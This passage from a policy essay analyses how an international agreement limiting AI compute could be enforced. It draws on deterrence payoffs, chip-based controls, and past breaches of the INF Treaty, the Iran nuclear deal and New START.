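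The destruction wouldn't help China win either. The United States would already be ahead, and it could copy its models and methods to a safe place before the attack. Plan A also lets countries keep some computing power in "cold storage", out of the other side's reach, in proportion to what they had before the deal. According to Davidson, China would go from having about half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

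Gan's payoffs can show how much that last point matters. Suppose each country's share of control matches its share of the two countries' compute, and destroying the data centers brings the risk of catastrophe back down to 10%. With equal shares before and after, an injured country would prefer destruction to racing if its own loss from the destruction were less than 1.7. With Davidson's figures, China would prefer it only if its loss were below about 0.55, while the United States would accept a loss of up to 2.8. China's threat to punish cheating this way would therefore be much weaker than the American one.

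Fear of AI does make the threat to destroy compute more believable, since doing so reduces the danger, while racing increases it. Davidson accepts this, and says the arrangement depends on both governments remaining strongly convinced that a very fast intelligence explosion would be unacceptably dangerous. He worries that this conviction would not last through changes of president and public opinion, and that even a few days of hesitation could be fatal.

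As a possible fix, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies, and no government could stop it.

The plan already allows a milder punishment, in which a country withholds the "continue" messages for a week and then resumes them. The other side would presumably do the same, so both would lose a week of computing, but neither would lose its data centers. The pause could start within hours, and its length could depend on the breach, from a few days for an undeclared cluster to months for something worse. It would fail if the violator had secretly disabled the mechanism, which Davidson considers possible. It also wouldn't affect hidden chips that never needed the messages. But the violator's lawful data centers would still stop, and that loss could be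 several times larger than the gain from a small hidden project.

### Leaving a breach little to gain

Reducing *G*, the gain from a breach, is another way to satisfy the penalty formula. Halving it has the same effect on the required penalty as doubling the chance of detection. Unlike better detection, reducing the gain can deter a breach even when the injured side would never dare to respond, because a breach that gains nothing isn't worth attempting.

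Slowing the build-up of compute is one way to do this. Davidson also suggests software measures. Governments could favor algorithms that work well only at very large scale, so that a small hidden project couldn't benefit much from them. They could also design the leading models and the chips in declared data centers so closely around each other that the models would run very inefficiently on other hardware. A violator that stole the best software would then get much less out of it. Neither measure helps against a country that misuses its own declared data centers, which have both the scale and the right chips.

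Agreements could use hardware rules against cheating in two ways. Under the first, chips record what they do and inspectors check the records. Under the second, chips block prohibited training runs, or stop working unless the other side gives permission. The first approach raises the chance of detection, which matters only if someone is willing to punish the violations inspectors find. The second directly reduces the gain from cheating, so it suits two governments that are both afraid to race.

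The technology for the second kind isn't ready. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors with continuous physical access to chips, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms that allow finer control. They say remote methods of checking chips are at an early stage, and think owners could probably get around them if nobody knew where the chips were. An agreement that relies on chips to enforce the rules is also somewhat less flexible. Someone has to decide what the chips will refuse to do, and a government may not want a rival to have a say over computers that run its hospitals and banks.

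The gain from a breach also depends on how much damage a rival's lead can do. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race comes from expecting the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry and emphasizes resilience. A country that could withstand AI-enabled cyberattacks, or keep enough chips in reserve to catch up, would lose less if its rival got ahead.

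Adding resilience to Gan's payoffs shows that it can weaken deterrence. In the baseline, an unanswered breakout takes all of the injured country's strategic stake, worth 2. If better defenses let the country keep part of that stake, the violator gains that much less. Once the country can keep more than 25%, it does better by waiting than by racing, so its threat to race is no longer believable. But a breakout remains tempting until the country can keep about 44%, above which the violator does better by complying and no threat is needed. Between those two levels, the country would not race in reply, and a breakout would still benefit the violator. A government building up its defenses would have to pass through that range, and while there it would need some other penalty that it was willing to impose.

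## How breaches of past arms agreements were answered

In January 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published the essay "After Detection—What?" The debate at the time was mostly about how to detect cheating on arms agreements. Iklé argued that detection would not be enough, because a violator that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" had little reason to fear inspectors.

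Iklé's RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) divided the possible consequences of a breach into four: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains why Iklé expected little from most of them. World opinion is weak because people forget quickly. Sanctions are hard to keep up because the injured government usually cares more about its long-term policies than about a past breach. Restoring the military situation only takes back what the violator gained, which Iklé summed up from the cheater's side as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A penalty that only equals the gain fails to deter whenever the violator might escape detection.

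Iklé thought that deterrence required a "double sacrifice" from the injured side, which had to spend more on defense and also risk a faster military competition. A government that fears the competition more than the breach will refuse to take that risk, and Iklé expected doves to resist any military reply on the grounds that it would make nuclear war more likely. His argument, made four years before Snyder's essay, is close to the stability–instability paradox applied to treaties.

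A state may reply weakly to a breach because it fears a wider arms race, but also because the evidence is poor, its allies disagree, or the breach matters little militarily. In each of the three cases below, the reply was long delayed or mild, and more than one of these reasons could explain it.

### Russia's banned missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, but it allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how Russia took advantage of this exception. Russia tested a new cruise missile, the 9M729, to well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a naval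 or air-launched weapon. It then tested the same missile to less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. American intelligence had to work out that both sets of tests involved one missile, which could therefore fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher on land.

The United States publicly charged Russia with violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in July 2014, about six years after Russia began testing the 9M729 cruise missile. The Obama administration had told Congress of its concerns in late 2011 and raised them with Moscow in May 2013. Russia denied the violation and deployed the missile in December 2016. By late 2018 it had several battalions equipped with it.

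The breach had modest military value, partly because Russia had other ways to hit the same targets. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had acknowledged in 1988 that the Soviet Union could aim its long-range missiles at Europe once its intermediate-range ones were gone. James Mattis told the Senate in early 2017, shortly before becoming defense secretary, that the missile would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Still, deploying it made the violation worse. A former Obama administration official, in remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), called deployment more substantial than testing and said that no "magic bullet" would bring Russia back into compliance.

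Washington could respond to Russia's violation of the INF Treaty by continuing talks, developing a matching missile, placing more air- and sea-launched missiles around Russia, improving its defenses, suspending other arms treaties, or leaving the INF Treaty itself. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, thought there were better responses than abandoning treaties. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, warned Congress that Russia might welcome an American exit, in which case leaving would reward it. Woolf (2019), in *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, reports that two House Democrats made the same complaint when the United States did leave, saying it gave Russia a "free pass for violating" the treaty.

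The Obama administration relied on diplomacy. The Pentagon also planned new military investments, but said it would make them whether or not Russia complied. The Congressional Research Service points out that this could remove Russia's incentive to comply. In December 2017 the Trump administration tried something closer to a graded response. It began research on a matching missile, announced economic measures against the organizations behind the 9M729, and promised to stop both if Russia returned to compliance. Ten months later, Trump announced that the United States would leave. The treaty lapsed on August 2, 2019, eleven years after the tests began.

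Fear of an arms race explains little of the delay before 2014, when the evidence was still incomplete. Alliance politics mattered more afterward. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general would say only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment", and the allies did not fully endorse the American finding until that December. European governments were also unlikely to host new missiles after the protests that such deployments had caused in the 1980s. Fear of a race is clearest in June 2019, when NATO's defense ministers said the alliance would not mirror Russia and did not want "a new arms race". But they ruled out only new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, and were still willing to consider exercises, surveillance and better air defenses.

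The United States, which would have had to do most of the racing, chose to end the INF Treaty's limits. Trump cited China as well as Russia, since China had never joined the treaty and was building up land-based missiles that the treaty barred the United States from matching. The treaty was therefore worth less to Washington in 2018 than in 1987, whatever Russia did. Russia also had reasons to want to leave. In 2007 its defense minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted intermediate-range missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* adds that many Russians thought the treaty burdened their country more than the United States.

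This case may illustrate a danger that violators face. A rival they expect to stay in an agreement can leave it for reasons unrelated to the breach. Russia's missile was at most a modest threat, but the United States responded by abandoning the limits altogether, partly because of a third country. The case is therefore a poor example of two sides too afraid of an arms race to enforce their agreement.

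### Iran's steps away from the nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. In May 2018 Trump took the United States out of the deal and began restoring American sanctions, although the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits.

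After waiting a year, Iran announced that it would drop some of its commitments every sixty days unless the remaining parties, above all the Europeans, made up for the trade it had lost. Iran argued that the deal entitled it to do this once another party had stopped meeting its obligations, so it saw what the Europeans called breaches as a graded response to an American breach.

| Date | Limit in the deal | What Iran did |
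|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | Exceeded the stockpile limit |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enriched to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Restricted research on advanced centrifuges | Dropped the restrictions |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground Fordow site | Resumed enrichment there |
| January 2020 | A cap on the number of centrifuges | Said it would no longer observe any cap |
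| January 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enriched to 20% |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enriched to 60% |

Iran's early steps, such as enriching uranium to 4.5% instead of 3.67%, hardly changed how soon it could have a bomb. Enriching to 60% shortened that time a great deal, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade (about 90% enrichment) is done by that point. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough, by the IAEA's yardstick, for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

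Britain, France and Germany could respond to Iranian violations of the nuclear deal with a procedure known as snapback. Any party to the deal could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. But snapback could only restore all six earlier resolutions at once, which would almost certainly end the deal.

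The three governments began the deal's formal dispute process in January 2020, but they said they were not joining the American campaign of maximum pressure and did not take the matter to the Council. Iran's foreign minister warned that month that Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, if they did. The United States tried to trigger snapback itself later that year. Nearly every other Council member replied that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures.

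Talks to revive the 2015 Iran nuclear deal began in April 2021. Within days, sabotage damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and, two days after the sabotage, announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its largest step so far. The talks failed the following year.

The penalties finally came in 2025. On June 12 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on June 22 the United States struck three nuclear sites. On August 28 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned a month later.

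Iran announced its steps and inspectors measured the results, so weak evidence cannot explain the six-year delay. The small military value of the breaches may explain European patience in 2019, but not in the four years after enrichment reached 60%. Alliance politics played a larger part at first, because European governments blamed Washington for starting the crisis and were reluctant to punish Iran for responding to it. That reason weakened after 2021, when the Biden administration was also trying to restore the deal.

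Fear of what would follow the deal's collapse probably explains most of the later delay. If Iran left the NPT, it might build a bomb, and Israel or the United States might go to war to stop it. Saudi Arabia's crown prince had said in 2018 that his country would match an Iranian bomb as soon as possible. The European governments also kept hoping to negotiate. But the case differs from the paradox in one respect, because none of the three European governments intended to race Iran. They feared what Iran would do next, and Iran encouraged that fear. Iran was in much the same position as Pakistan in Kapur's account.

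Two things weakened the protection this fear gave Iran. The right to use snapback was due to expire on October 18, 2025, so the Europeans could no longer save the penalty for later. And the countries that used force were Israel, which had never been a party to the deal, and the United States, which had left it. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter either country. Because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, the bombing is weak evidence of how either would treat an illegal data center in the other's territory.

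The strikes also disrupted inspections, which matters for any agreement that depends on them. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency could no longer verify where the uranium enriched to 60% was.

### Matching Russia under New START

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side eighteen inspections a year. The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities exempt, saying Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission.

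In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation on both counts. In February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, a step the United States considered legally invalid. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) quotes the Russian foreign ministry, which said circumstances had changed since the treaty was signed because Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". The ministry promised that Russia would still respect the numerical limits and give notice of missile launches.

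So Russia had openly breached the rules on verification but had not openly exceeded the limits on weapons. Even so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the State Department concluded that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify the limit on deployed warheads. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so even a small hidden increase would have put it over.

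The United States answered by withholding roughly what Russia was withholding. It refused to provide its regular data in March 2023, and on June 1 it added three more measures, listed in the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It stopped notifying Russia of changes in the status and location of its missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and withheld technical data from missile tests. The department called the measures proportionate and reversible, and offered to undo them if Russia complied. The United States still kept to the treaty's numerical limits and kept announcing missile launches under an older agreement.

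This was the easiest kind of graded response to carry out, and it did not work. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that Russian officials "refused to change their current course" at a meeting shortly before June 2. The penalty was probably too light. Losing the visas had almost no effect on Russia, which had not asked to send an inspection team to the United States since February 2020. In May 2023, the United States also published the totals for its own forces, a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia in March.

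Fear of an arms race is a plausible explanation for such a mild reply. A harsher reply involving strategic nuclear arms would have meant leaving New START or exceeding its limits, and either could have released Russia from the limits too. When American analysts had earlier proposed suspending the treaty over the INF violation, opponents warned that Russia could enlarge its forces and that the United States would lose valuable information about them. But the small size of the breach explains the reply equally well. If Russia was still near the agreed number of warheads, the United States had little reason to build more. Only a large, undisputed increase in Russian warheads would have shown which explanation was right, and none occurred before the treaty ended.

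New START expired on February 5, 2026, because the parties had already used the one extension it allowed. The breach, the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal all helped prevent a replacement. Putin proposed that both sides respect the main limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, Trump declined, saying he would seek a broader arrangement that included China.

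Russia used its cooperation with inspectors as leverage in a quarrel over Ukraine, rather than trying to get ahead in secret. A government could do the same with an AI agreement. During a crisis over Taiwan or trade, it could turn inspectors away from its data centers while insisting that it was still observing the compute limits. The other side would then not know whether anyone was breaching the limits in those data centers.

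### What three selected cases can show

These cases are a biased sample. We know about them because someone noticed the breach or the violator announced it, so the sample omits secret breaches that succeeded. It also omits breaches that governments considered but rejected because they feared the response. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) acknowledge a similar problem in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, whose four cases all involve violations, but they still doubt that anyone can reliably deter a determined violator. In their one peaceful success, the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to destroy an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk that the United States had detected in 1983. The agreement followed years of unwavering American demands and a change of leadership in Moscow. Roberts likewise found few cases in which a country returned to compliance without a change of regime.

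The three cases show that governments can tolerate a breach for years, even when the evidence is good. They are much weaker evidence of why governments do this, because in each case something besides fear could explain at least part of the delay. Koch and colleagues suggest another explanation. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared far more about continuing to cheat than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Britain and France, for example, were tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles by 1927. If that is the usual reason for inaction, it may apply less to AI, since both governments would have a great deal at stake.

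No one expected the end of the INF Treaty or New START to bring catastrophe by itself, since each side had enough nuclear weapons to deter the other with or without the limits. The paradox predicts that states will hesitate most to answer a breach when the agreement's collapse looks most dangerous. The record is consistent with this, since the Europeans hesitated for a long time over Iran, while the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty. But two or three cases cannot establish a pattern, especially when they differ in so many other ways.

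The United States took about ten months after Russia refused an inspection to put all its New START countermeasures in place. It took five years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation to leave the INF Treaty, and the Europeans took six years after Iran's first breach to restore UN sanctions. The reply that was easiest to make and reverse came fastest, which gives some support to the argument for graded responses, but it also achieved the least.

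### Speed, visibility and lasting gains

An AI agreement might not survive delays like the six years between the first tests of Russia's missile and the public accusation. In Gan's baseline, the response window is never longer than twelve months. The wronged government would have to act on partial evidence, like the United States had around 2009, when it knew of a missile but not whether the missile was illegal. If it waited until it was as certain as the United States was in 2014, it could respond years too late.

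A hidden training run would also be harder to detect than a missile test or an enrichment plant. Missiles must be flight-tested before anyone can rely on them, and Iran wanted its breaches noticed because it was bargaining. A government training a prohibited model would have no reason to announce it. Continuous inspections could partly make up for this. The INF Treaty allowed inspections only in its first thirteen years, so no one had the right to inspect the 9M729 on site when Russia began testing it. Inspectors inside declared data centers would have a much better view of activity there, but not of activity at other sites.

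Even good monitoring might leave the kind of ambiguity that Russia exploited when it split its tests between two launchers. A developer could similarly divide a prohibited project into several runs, each below the compute limit. Inspectors might record every run correctly and still need time to recognize that the runs were part of one project.

The gains from an AI breach could also be harder to reverse. The United States demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729 missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment, and inspectors could have watched that happen. Iran can dilute its enriched uranium or ship it abroad, as it shipped out most of its low-enriched stockpile in 2015. But it cannot unlearn how to run advanced centrifuges, and the gains from an illegal training run are more like that knowledge than like missiles or uranium. The advantage could grow if the resulting model helps with further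 research, whereas deploying one missile battalion doesn't speed up the next.

This gives the injured side more reason to respond early, before the violator has learned much. It may also make a late response look pointless. Iklé worried that governments would not jeopardize their long-term policies to counter "an accomplished evasion", and a finished training run would already be one when inspectors found it. A late response could still affect the next run, for instance by making the violator surrender chips, but it could not restore the position before the breach.
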